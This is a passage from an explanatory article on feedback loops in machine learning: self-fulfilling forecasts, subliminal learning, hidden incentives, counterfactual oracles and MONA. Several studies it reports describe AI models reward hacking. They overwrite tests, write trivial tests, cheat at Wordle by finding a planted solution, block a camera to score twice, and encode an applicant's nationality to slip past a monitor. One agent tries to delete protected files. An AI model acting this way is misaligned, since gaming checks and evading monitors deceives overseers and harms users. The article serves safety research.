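Solving this gives b = kδ/m, so the model's own excess bias is at most δ(m + k)/m. The loop gain is k/(m + k), which stays below 1 as long as people keep labelling some of the data. The limit on the model's excess bias is 2δ if the model labels half of the new examples and 5δ if it labels 80%.

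The researchers tested this on three tasks.

- In a set of small images, half of which showed dogs, the classifier began with little extra bias. When it labelled 80% of new images, its share of "dog" predictions rose by only 0.8 percentage points.
- In photos of activities where 70% of the people were labelled female, the first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% with 80% model labels and 95% with 50%. Activities with mostly male labels became more male.
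- In a text-completion task, beam search raised the average number of quotation marks per output, a sign of repetitive text, from 2.5 to 5.7. Random sampling from the likelier words raised it only from 0.4 to 0.6.

A developer may not notice the problem, because the dog classifier's accuracy improved as its dataset grew. Taori and Hashimoto addressed the problem in beam search by overfitting the model to its training text, which made its outputs behave more like random samples. This reduced the final number of quotation marks to 0.8, but the text became less coherent and the model copied more of its training data.

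The experiments assume that the photos and prompts people supply never change, and that users post every output. Selective posting could strengthen or weaken the bias, depending on what users prefer.

### Subliminal learning

Training on a model's output can also pass on traits that a reader would not find in that output. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and then had it write sequences of numbers. They kept only the outputs that consisted entirely of correctly formatted numbers, and fine-tuned the original model on 10,000 of them. When asked for its favourite animal, the fine-tuned model chose the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before fine-tuning.

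The same process passed on a harmful trait. Another teacher had become misaligned after training on insecure code. The researchers also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output, but its student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Students of ordinary teachers did so less than 1% of the time.

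The effect seems to depend on the teacher and student starting from the same parameters. Suppose fine-tuning has moved the teacher's parameters slightly in some direction. Cloud and colleagues prove that if the student takes a small training step to imitate the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, its parameters don't move against that direction and generally move along it. The student can therefore acquire the teacher's preference for owls while learning only to copy the numbers it outputs. For a student with different starting parameters, the same training step would have no particular connection with owls.

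This dependence limits the risk from mixed text on the web. Xie and Hu (2026) note in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that the trait did not pass between teachers and students with different base models. They also distinguish the effect from model collapse, because it can occur after one round of training and without making the student worse. Simon Schrodi and colleagues later found that the effect was fragile and that paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it. The risk is greatest when a company trains a new version of a model on the output of an older version with the same starting parameters, and checking that output for unwanted content would not be enough to remove the risk.

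### Do stories about dangerous AI make AI dangerous?

Web text includes novels, news reports and research papers about AI systems that deceive people. A language model trained on such text may learn to predict that an AI assistant will deceive people, and then do so itself when it plays that role.

Researchers at Anthropic tested a version of this idea in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025). Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the intended task, for example by rewriting a test so that a broken program passes. The researchers generated documents claiming that Anthropic's model Claude often did this, and others claiming it almost never did. The documents discussed the behaviour without demonstrating it. Further training on the first set made models more prone to reward hacking. Ordinary post-training, which teaches a model to act as an assistant,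 removed the most severe behaviour, such as overwriting tests.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text about AI behaving well or badly, then gave them scenarios in which an AI could choose a harmful action. The model trained on ordinary data chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI increased this rate, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced it to 9%. Post-training weakened these differences but did not eliminate them.

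This is good evidence that text about AI can influence a model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence that existing novels and news reports do much harm, because the researchers wrote the documents for the experiment and added far more of them than a model would normally see. Choosing the better answer to a short scenario is also easier than behaving well through a long task. The largest change came from adding good examples, so developers may gain more by adding accounts of well-behaved AI than by removing discussions of its dangers. Removing those discussions would also leave a model knowing less about failures that researchers might want it to help prevent.

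## When does a learner exploit its power to change its own data?

A system can change its data without benefiting, as the simulated platform's recommender did when it drove away less interested users. In other cases the change raises the system's score, and training may then teach the system to cause it. Krueger and colleagues tested when training has this effect.

Suppose a news site's recommender predicts clicks correctly 90% of the time for half of its readers and 60% of the time for the other half, so its overall accuracy is 75%. If engineers raise its accuracy on the hard-to-predict half to 70%, overall accuracy rises to 80%. But if the recommender shows those readers articles that bore them until they all leave, overall accuracy rises to 90% even though its predictions are no better.

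Krueger and colleagues call this a form of cheating, because the site's owners wanted better predictions for the readers they already had. The owners asked for high accuracy but didn't specify which ways of reaching it were acceptable.

### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

An incentive for some behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise the learner's score. The incentive is revealed if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would learn the behaviour more often than by chance, and hidden otherwise. The learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way.

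In ordinary supervised learning, for example, a model would score better if it memorized the answers to its final test. Developers hide this incentive by keeping the test out of the training data.

On the news site, the learner has an incentive to drive away readers who are harder to predict than others. The incentive stays hidden if training ignores how recommendations affect who visits next. Even if training reveals it, the learner may not act on it, perhaps because it is too hard to work out which articles make people leave.

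If a recommender doesn't change its audience, its training may be hiding the incentive to do so, or the recommender may not yet be good enough to exploit it. In the second case, a more capable recommender trained in the same way could start driving readers away. To avoid this ambiguity, Krueger and colleagues designed two tests so simple that a learner should easily pursue any incentive its training reveals.

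Hiding an incentive doesn't prohibit the behaviour, which can still occur by accident, or give the learner a reason to keep people as they are. Krueger and colleagues often prefer hiding the incentive to forbidding change, because readers may change their minds for good reasons, such as a convincing argument.

### Why the same loss can lead to different behaviour

The loss scores each prediction, and the training procedure determines which consequences of that prediction affect the learner. An ordinary training step reduces the loss on data already collected, so it ignores how the model will change later data. This is why retraining moved the coin-forecasting model away from its optimal forecasts.

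Suppose a developer runs several learners for a while and keeps those with the lowest loss. Each learner's loss depends partly on the data it produced, so this selection can favour a learner that made its own data easier, even though the loss function hasn't changed.

This kind of selection is an example of meta-learning, which uses one learning process to improve another. An inner loop trains each learner, and an outer loop uses the results to decide how training should continue. Krueger and colleagues mostly used population-based training.

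1. Many learners train in parallel for a fixed number of steps, called the interval.
2. The outer loop scores them and replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%.
3. It makes random changes to their settings, such as the size of each training step, and training continues.

Many outer loops adjust only the settings, but this one also copies the learned parameters. If one learner happens to behave in a way that improves its later data, that behaviour can therefore spread directly to others.

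### Test 1: a wrong forecast that pays off later

In the first test, a learner forecasts two numbers in every round. Both are random and average 0, so the best forecast for each is 0. The second number always has variance 1. The first normally has variance σ², but it is exactly 0 if the learner's forecast for the second number was above 0.5 in the previous round.

An electricity company could be in a similar position. Suppose a forecast of very high demand leads to a public appeal to save power, and the appeal makes the next day's demand unusually steady. An exaggerated forecast would then be wrong today but make tomorrow's demand easier to predict.

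The loss in the test is the squared error. If σ² is 1, a learner that always forecasts 0 for both numbers has an expected loss of 1 + 1 = 2 per round. A learner that forecasts just over 0.5 for the second number has an expected loss of about 1.25 on that number and none on the first, so the wrong forecast reduces the total loss.

Ordinary training shouldn't find this strategy. If the learner forecasts f for the second number, its expected error is 1 + f², so following the slope of the error always moves f back towards 0. The strategy's benefit comes a round later, and this calculation doesn't include it. A learner fails the test to the extent that it forecasts more than 0.5 anyway.

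### Test 2: a prisoner's dilemma against a past self

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but two players who cooperate do better than two who defect. In the second test, a single agent plays this game against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

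Defecting in any round earns half a point more in that round but lowers the next round's reward by one point. An agent that always defects averages −1/2 per round, while one that always cooperates averages 0.

Krueger and colleagues trained the agent to maximize only its present reward, so it should learn to defect. Cooperation counts as failure because the agent gives up present reward to improve its later situation, which the training was supposed to prevent. A truly myopic learner has no incentive to cause distribution shift, because the shift can improve only its later results.

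### What the tests found

Learners trained without an outer loop almost always passed both tests. Those in population-based training often failed, especially when the population was large and the interval was short. A large population is more likely to include a learner that happens to do unusually well over time, and short intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy it.

One cause is that an outer loop can act over a longer horizon than the inner one. To check this, the researchers replaced population-based training with another outer loop that adjusted the agent to maximize its total reward over the last T steps. Agents learned to cooperate only when T was greater than 1, so the problem is not specific to population-based training.

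However, population-based training also produced cooperation when the interval was a single step, so a longer horizon can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues propose a second cause, which is a correlation between an agent's present and past actions. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so its present reward tends to be higher. Selection based only on present reward can therefore favour cooperation.

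They illustrate this with five agents that all cooperate until one begins to defect. The table continues their example for the case where the agents change only when the outer loop copies one over another.

| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Other three | Copying at the end of the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 1 replaces agent 2 |
| 2 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 2 replaces agent 1 (no change) |
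| 3 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator replaces agent 1 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator replaces agent 1 (no change) |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator replaces agent 2 |

A defector gets a higher reward for one step, so the outer loop copies it once. Both defectors then get lower rewards because of their own earlier moves, and cooperators soon replace them.

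Correlation can mislead a learner even without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues showed this with a form of Q-learning that keeps a running average of the reward for each move. It picks the move with the higher average 90% of the time and a random move the other 10%. If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, so the agent would defect.

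But the agent tends to repeat its moves. When it mostly cooperates, most of its cooperative moves follow another cooperative move and earn 0, and when it mostly defects, most of its defections follow another defection and earn −1/2. The running averages can therefore make cooperation look about as good as defection. If the agent switches to defecting, the average for defection soon falls, and the agent switches back.

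In 3 of 5 runs, the Q-learning agent went on cooperating 80 to 90% of the time, but only 10 runs ended this way in a larger set of 30 that included those five. The researchers also had to start the agent with an artificial memory of a bad defection and set its initial previous move to "cooperate". Without such a start, it always learned to defect. So Q-learning can fail the test, but the experiment gives little reason to think it usually would.

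### A simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues then built a simulated news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, the recommender predicts which type of article the reader will click on, and the site puts that type at the top. Readers of the same type as this one then become more likely to return if the top article interests them, or less likely if it doesn't. They also become slightly more interested in that type of article.

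The researchers trained 20 recommenders at a time, each with its own copy of the site, and ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without. In the trials with it, an outer loop copied the most accurate recommenders every ten steps. The loop didn't adjust any settings, so its only effect was to select among recommenders.

With selection, accuracy improved faster, the mix of readers changed faster, and readers' interests changed more and faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted almost entirely of one type of reader.

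Some of the extra change might occur just because the selected recommenders are more accurate. The researchers therefore compared recommenders of equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, selection was associated with more change in the audience, while at low accuracy it was associated with less. They conclude that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the incentive. Another reading is that two recommenders can be equally accurate for different reasons, and the one whose audience changed more probably owes more of its accuracy to having readers who are easier to predict.

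### Context swapping

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperates gives up half a point and then moves to another copy. The next agent to enter the first copy, a competitor, gets the full one-point benefit, so the outer loop is less likely to select agents that cooperate.

This requires more learners than steps in the interval, so that no learner returns to the same copy before the next round of selection. The copies also must not influence each other.

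Context swapping brought the results of both tests close to those of ordinary training and stopped the Q-learning agents from settling on cooperation. It worked less well for small populations with short intervals. With 10 learners and an interval of one step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The method failed on the simulated news site. Under population-based training, it had no clear effect on how much the audience changed, and without an outer loop, it made the recommenders learn more slowly. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the copies of the site drift apart. Readers of one type might come to prefer sport in one copy and politics in another, so a recommender adapted to the first copy predicts poorly in the second. In the two small tests, by contrast, the rules are the same in every copy.

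Another difficulty is that a real site can't copy its readers. It could divide them into groups, but people in different groups talk to each other and share articles. Other remedies change what the learner optimizes instead of where it trains.

### Could product trials act as an outer loop?

These experiments use toy environments, and the researchers built the shift into them. The results show that adding an outer loop can reveal an incentive that ordinary training hides, but not how often this happens in real products or how large the effect would be. Even in the simulation, the pattern held only if the site began with a roughly equal mix of readers and the mix changed faster than readers' interests.

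Few companies are likely to select among thousands of recommenders every few minutes, but many choose between models by A/B testing. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) quotes a description of this practice at Netflix, where engineers test a new algorithm on past data, then try it on some users before giving it to everyone. According to *Ranking by engagement* (2023), the leaders of online platforms care most about whether users stay in the long run.

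A long trial has the main features of an outer loop. The company runs several models, lets each affect its own users, and keeps the one with the best score. Suppose model A gets clicks on 50% of its recommendations every week. Model B starts at 48%, but it gradually changes its users' tastes, which raises its click rate by one percentage point a week. A looks better after one week, but B averages 51.5% over eight weeks, so the company adopts B. The selection rewarded B for changing its users, even though neither model's training did.

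This comparison is an inference from how such trials work, not an experimental result. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) offer the closest support in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, where they point out that anyone who chooses a recommender to deploy also implicitly chooses its effects on users.

The effect is probably weaker when a company chooses between models than in the toy experiments. A company compares a handful of models, perhaps a few times a year, whereas population-based training failed most often with large populations and frequent selection. Engineers can also reject a model that wins for a bad reason, if they notice it. However, a product trial can last long enough for people to change, and a company may repeat such trials for years, which could strengthen the effect.

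In the example, A would win a trial of less than five weeks. That is the right result if B succeeds by making people easier to please. But if B succeeds by helping users discover a subject they are glad to have found, the short trial would reject the better product. Even in a long trial, click rates alone can't distinguish between the two cases.

### Would a language model pass the test?

Language models first learn by predicting the next token in existing text. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* argues that this is less short-sighted than it sounds. A model's internal calculations at one token also feed into its predictions for later ones, so training adjusts them to help with the whole sequence. But the text is fixed at this stage, so the model can learn to prepare for later tokens but gets no practice in influencing its data.

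Later training, in which the model acts and receives rewards, could be different. In *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, Krueger proposes using the prisoner's dilemma test to check whether language models are consequence-blind, meaning that they don't pursue incentives to influence their environment.

One version of the test would describe the game in a prompt, but the result might depend on the wording. Krueger prefers to fine-tune the model on present reward alone and see whether it still learns to cooperate. He would treat cooperation as fairly strong evidence that the model is dangerous. This seems too strong, because a language model is trained on many stories and essays about people who make sacrifices for later benefits, and it might cooperate by imitating them. Krueger acknowledges that imitation could explain why a model fails the test. A reply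 to the proposal suggests using an invented language, so that the model has less relevant text to imitate.

A capable model might also recognize the test, especially since the original paper is probably in its training data. More generally, a model that is aware of its training may act to influence what it learns.

### Over-optimization without retraining

A language model can adapt to feedback without any change to its parameters, because its earlier answers and the reactions to them stay in its context (the text it receives as input) and affect what it writes next. In-context reward hacking occurs when a model uses this feedback to improve its score on some goal while doing worse at what people wanted.

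Alexander Pan and colleagues described the problem in 2024. As Wan, Chen and colleagues recount in *LCO* (2026), Pan's team had GPT-4 repeatedly revise tweets to get more engagement, and the tweets became more toxic. In another task, an agent based on GPT-3.5 tried to delete protected files to complete its work.

Wan and colleagues repeated the tweet task with these two models and two others whose parameters are public. They also gave the models tasks with simulated tools, where mistakes could leak private data or lose money.

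| Model | Runs in which tweets became more toxic | Tool tasks with unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 32% |
| GPT-4 | 76% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 85% | 33% |

If toxicity varied only at random, it would still trend upwards in about half of the runs, so the 55% for GPT-3.5 in the first column is weak evidence by itself. But the average upward trend was statistically significant for all four models. GPT-3.5 estimated how engaging the tweets were, and no real readers saw them, so the experiment shows what the models do when someone rewards estimated engagement.

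Explicit safety instructions help. Wan and colleagues' method has the model list safety rules before it starts, then generate several candidate answers and combine them. This reduced the share of runs with rising toxicity from 76% to 37% for GPT-4. For GPT-3.5 and Qwen on the tweet task, however, a simpler prompt that tells the model to put safety first worked better.

The score can also become misleading without any harmful side effect. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024; a different group from Alexander Pan's) used one model as both the author and the judge of college application essays. The process started with 23 essays written by people. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay and gave advice, and the author revised it. Human annotators scored the essays using the same criteria.

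With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Another copy of the judge, which saw each essay without the earlier conversation, gave scores close to the human ones, so the inflation came from the repeated exchange and not just from using a model as a judge. When the author and judge saw different amounts of the earlier conversation, the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was no longer statistically significant. GPT-4 showed a smaller gap, and human annotators rated its later essays higher than its earlier ones.

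Wrong feedback can make a model abandon a correct answer. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave models programming problems in which some of the tests had wrong answers. In one example, a model wrote a program that passed every correct test but failed a wrong one. After seeing the failure, the model changed the program to pass the wrong test, and the new version failed most of the correct ones. Both open and proprietary models did this. Training on examples with wrong tests reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

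These failures come from fitting the feedback too closely, so they can occur even when the model doesn't influence its judge. They resemble over-optimizing a fixed reward model, except that the optimization happens within one conversation. Developers therefore can't rule them out by making training myopic.

Models can also carry an exploit from one task to the next. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier games. The researchers had left the solution where a model could find it. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often needed several games to find it, but once they cheated, they almost always cheated again. Two other models, Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5, never cheated.

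A model can easily repeat a successful trick when its context contains a record of it. This is a simpler explanation for the behaviour, which the researchers call "addictive". They could separate the two explanations by erasing the record of the first cheat but telling the model where the solution is. If the model then cheated just as often, knowing the trick would be enough to explain the pattern.

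## Can a learner be built to ignore its own influence on the data?

Suppose a website publishes a forecast of the chance that a certain bank will fail this month. If the forecast is below 50%, most depositors leave their money in the bank, and it fails with probability 0.10. If the forecast is 50% or higher, enough depositors withdraw their money that the bank fails with probability 0.95. The site's owner scores the forecaster by squared error.

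| Forecast | Chance of failure once published | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 |

Both forecasts are accurate, but the second has about half the error, because a nearly certain event is easier to predict. A forecaster that minimizes its error in every way it can, including by influencing depositors, will announce the failure and so cause it. LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* calls a forecast self-fulfilling if making it raises the chance that it comes true.

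In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a company builds a machine to make accurate predictions, and its staff argue about what it will do. An intern points out that when several predictions would each come true if the machine made them, it must end up with one of them. A mathematician answers that a machine which only moves its predictions towards past observations isn't picking the best one, and might cycle between predictions. An economist compares it to a prediction market, where traders can profit by causing events that their rivals don't expect. The story doesn't settle the argument, and the answer depends largely on how the machine learns.

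### Why honest forecasts can score badly

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can't expect a better score by reporting anything other than what they believe. Squared error is one example. This guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956.

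In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study forecasts that can influence the events they predict. They call a forecast honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that it equals the chance of the event once people have seen the forecast. For every strictly proper scoring rule, they construct a case where the only honest forecast doesn't get the best score. Under mild conditions on how the world responds to the forecast, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, except possibly when it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

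The earlier coin example shows why. Raising the forecast from the honest 0.75 to 0.76 adds only 0.00006 to the error, because the penalty is the square of a small mismatch. The resulting change in the coin reduces the error by 0.001.

Oesterheld and colleagues give their own bank-run example, in which a forecast p produces a run with probability

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are honest. Under squared error, the 10% and 90% forecasts each have an expected error of 0.09. But a forecast of 100% produces a run 94.6% of the time, so its expected error is only 0.054. The best-scoring forecaster therefore says that a run is certain, which is harmful and slightly false.

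With two outcomes and squared error, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the truth is at most the strength of the influence times the forecast's distance from 50%. In the coin example, this limit is 0.2 × 0.333 = 0.067, which equals the gap between the best-scoring forecast of 0.833 and the true chance of 0.767. Weak influence therefore causes only small errors.

### Can a better scoring rule fix this?

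For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show that some scoring rules bring the best-scoring forecast as close to an honest one as the designer likes, if the forecast's influence has a known limit. But these rules penalize errors very unevenly. If the outcome's probability can shift as much as the forecast does, and the designer wants an error below 0.01, their rule makes accuracy near 67% about 130,000 times as important as accuracy near 50%. A model trained on it might learn almost nothing about questions with probabilities near 50%. They prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this kind of defect, and that with three or more outcomes no rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

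These rules also leave the forecaster with a reason to favour one honest forecast over another. A designer could choose a rule that gives confident forecasts of survival the highest scores, so the forecaster would gain by keeping the bank open. But the designer would then have chosen which outcome the forecaster should bring about, and the forecaster would still not be ignoring its influence.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models yes-or-no forecasts with audits and finds a simple class of scoring rules that removes the incentive to manipulate. The result depends on the model's assumptions about how forecasts change the world. The other designs change which consequences count towards the score.

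### Score only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle, a question-answering system that learns only from answers nobody sees.

1. The oracle writes its answer.
2. With some small probability, an "erasure" occurs. The system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer automatically.
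3. Otherwise, the system ends the oracle's episode with a reward of 0, and only then do people read the answer.

The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so its best answer is a prediction of what will happen if nobody reads it. If depositors stay calm without a forecast, it will give the bank a 10% chance of failing. That forecast will also be accurate when the site publishes it.

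A learner that ignores its own influence can be wrong once its predictions are published. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, where publishing a prediction changed the actual profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones. If a company would have earned 6 without a forecast, the network predicts 6, but publishing that prediction raises the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A published forecast of 10.5 would have been accurate, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

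A prediction that ignores its own influence can turn out wrong and still be useful as a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will prove false because someone acted on them. For example, a forecast of the deaths a flood would cause without a warning is useful even if the warning saves everyone.

The design has practical limits. If erasures occur 1% of the time, 10,000 questions provide only about 100 scored answers, and nobody can use those answers. The automatic scorer must also be able to find the correct answer. An oracle asked whether a drug works learns nothing unless someone tests the drug after an erasure. And if people respond to an erased answer by asking a second oracle the same question, the first should predict what happens after they read the second one's answer, so an oracle's answer can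 again affect the outcome being predicted.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes an oracle whose answers are erased only in the model it uses for planning. People still receive every answer, but the accuracy of the oracle's forecasts depends on how well that model represents a world without those answers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits the oracle to a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. This stops it from writing a persuasive message, but people still read every answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore warn against questions where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely, such as the bank forecast.

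### Give no credit for later effects

Myopic training, like ordinary supervised learning, gives a forecast no credit for making later outcomes easier to predict. This removes the incentive to cause the failure, but the bank may still fail. If the site retrains its forecaster on many months of results and the first forecast is 0.3, banks fail 10% of the time and the forecast moves to 0.10, where it stays. With a first forecast of 0.6, they fail 95% of the time and the forecast settles at 0.95. In Oesterheld and colleagues' smoother example, retraining from 59% leads to 10%, while retraining from 61% leads to 90%. The loop gain at 60% is about 1.2, so small differences near that point grow.

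Oesterheld and colleagues still regard this as an improvement, because the starting point determines the result and nothing searches for the most predictable outcome. A careful owner could start with a low forecast. But one false rumour that pushed the forecast above 50% for a single round of retraining would move the loop to the bad result.

Short-sighted training also doesn't guarantee a short-sighted model. Demski's essay *Partial Agency* considers a model with an inner optimizer, meaning the model itself searches for ways to reach some goal. Such a model could give short-sighted answers throughout training while having longer-term aims, and training based only on its answers would not remove those aims. Selection among models, which context swapping tries to neutralize, is a separate way for a model to be rewarded for its influence on later data.

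### Cut the credit along chosen paths

A less drastic approach removes credit for only some of the learner's effects. It starts with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show how an agent's decision affects other variables and its reward. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) shows how to tell from the graph alone which variables an agent could have an incentive to control. In a news recommender's diagram, one path runs from the recommendation to a click, and another runs through the reader's tastes to later clicks.

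*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes objectives that don't reward a learner for effects through variables the designer has marked as off limits. Suppose article A gets 50 clicks and changes readers' tastes in a way that brings 10 more later, while article B gets 55 and changes nothing. A gets more clicks in total, 60 to 55. But if the designer marks tastes as off limits and calculates the reward as though they had stayed at a chosen baseline, B scores higher, 55 to 50.

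The same calculation works for the bank. Suppose the bank would fail 10% of the time if depositors saw no forecast, and the designer scores forecasts as though depositors had not seen them. A forecast of 0.95 then has an expected error of 0.81 instead of 0.0475. The best forecast is 0.10, which a counterfactual oracle would also give.

This method requires the designer to have a causal model instead of hidden answers, and a mistake in the model can restore the incentive. For example, if the designer marks only the depositors as off limits, but other banks also read the forecast and stop lending to the one in trouble, the learner still has an incentive to influence the outcome through those banks. The method also doesn't protect the marked variable from accidental changes.

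### Penalize changes in what people want

A penalty can discourage accidental changes as well as those that increase the learner's reward. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues trained recommenders on simulated users, with and without a penalty for shifting the users' preferences. They judged the recommendations by the preferences users had at the time, the preferences they started with, and the preferences they would have had if the recommendations had been random.

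| Preferences used to judge the recommendations | Score without penalty | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Those at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those at the start | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the recommender satisfied the preferences it had led users to have but did badly by their original ones. The penalty lowered the first score by 30% and greatly improved the other two. When the researchers used estimated preferences instead of the simulation's true ones, the unpenalized recommender's total rose from 6.33 to 8.91. An operator, who can only estimate preferences, might therefore underestimate the problem.

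Every such penalty measures change from a baseline, and both baselines here have problems. Using people's starting preferences can lock in old interests. Random recommendations are not neutral either, since a random selection of the web's videos would also change some viewers. The designer has to decide which changes in people's preferences are acceptable before calculating the penalty.

### MONA: short-sighted training, far-sighted approval

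Purely myopic training has an obvious cost, because many useful actions pay off only later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to recover some of this value. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step, training maximizes only

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer can look ahead, but must not use what actually happens after the action. If the agent takes a step whose purpose the overseer can't see, it earns nothing for that step, even if the step leads to a large reward later.

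Researchers at Google DeepMind compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tasks, using the same rewards for both methods and varying only the optimization horizon.

In the first task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The reward for writing tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that its programs could easily pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

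In the second task, a model summarized a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. In one case, it described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without knowing nationality, and changing the stated nationality didn't affect its decisions.

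The monitor that penalized mentions of nationality had surprisingly little effect. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded such mentions, and the ordinary model still left nationality out. It may have learned to do so before this training.

The third task was a small grid where an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in two. Each box earns 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01. If the intended route takes 10 steps and the trick takes 25, the intended route earns 0.90 and the trick earns 1.75. Under MONA, the step that blocks the camera loses 0.01 and receives no approval, so training gives the agent no incentive to take it.

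*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) calculated the rates for this task from the original team's published data, then replaced the exact approval values with approval from simple trained classifiers.

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best run with learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

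The last row is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that usually fails at everything has little chance to cheat. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most versions only once. Longer training might teach the agent either to do the task or to cheat.

The source of the approval matters. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on the results of a frozen copy of the loan model, the trained model learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy, and the cheating returned. In any long-running system, overseers need to learn from past results to improve, but if a developer keeps retraining them on outcomes that the agent has influenced, the same incentive may return more slowly.

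MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as flattering a user or persuading the overseer that a bad action is good. And it gives up strategies that work for reasons the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a mistake and an overseer would probably not have approved. Because MONA gives up such strategies, they advised against using it on the models of early 2025, whose failures they thought developers could still detect and correct.

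### Does a language model have any reason to influence its text?

A model that learns only from human-written text can't change that text, so *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls this training consequence-blind. Suppose half the training documents open with "Dear" and continue with a standard formula, while the other half are hard to predict throughout. Predicting "Dear" too often would make the model worse at predicting first words and no better at predicting later ones, since its guesses don't change how each document continues.

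The argument covers only what training rewards. A model that was never rewarded for influencing events can still imitate people who try to influence them. To predict a central banker's speech well, for example, it has to produce words that would calm depositors, because the banker would choose such words.

The argument weakens when a model's output enters the training data of its successors. Each training round still fits text that already exists, so the model isn't rewarded for shaping the next dataset. The retrained bank forecaster had the same protection, but it doesn't stop the loop from settling on a self-fulfilling pattern. If many web pages claim that a chatbot answers a certain question with "blue", the next version may learn to say "blue", which makes the claim true. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* concedes that it isn't clear what a model should output when it is in effect predicting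 itself.

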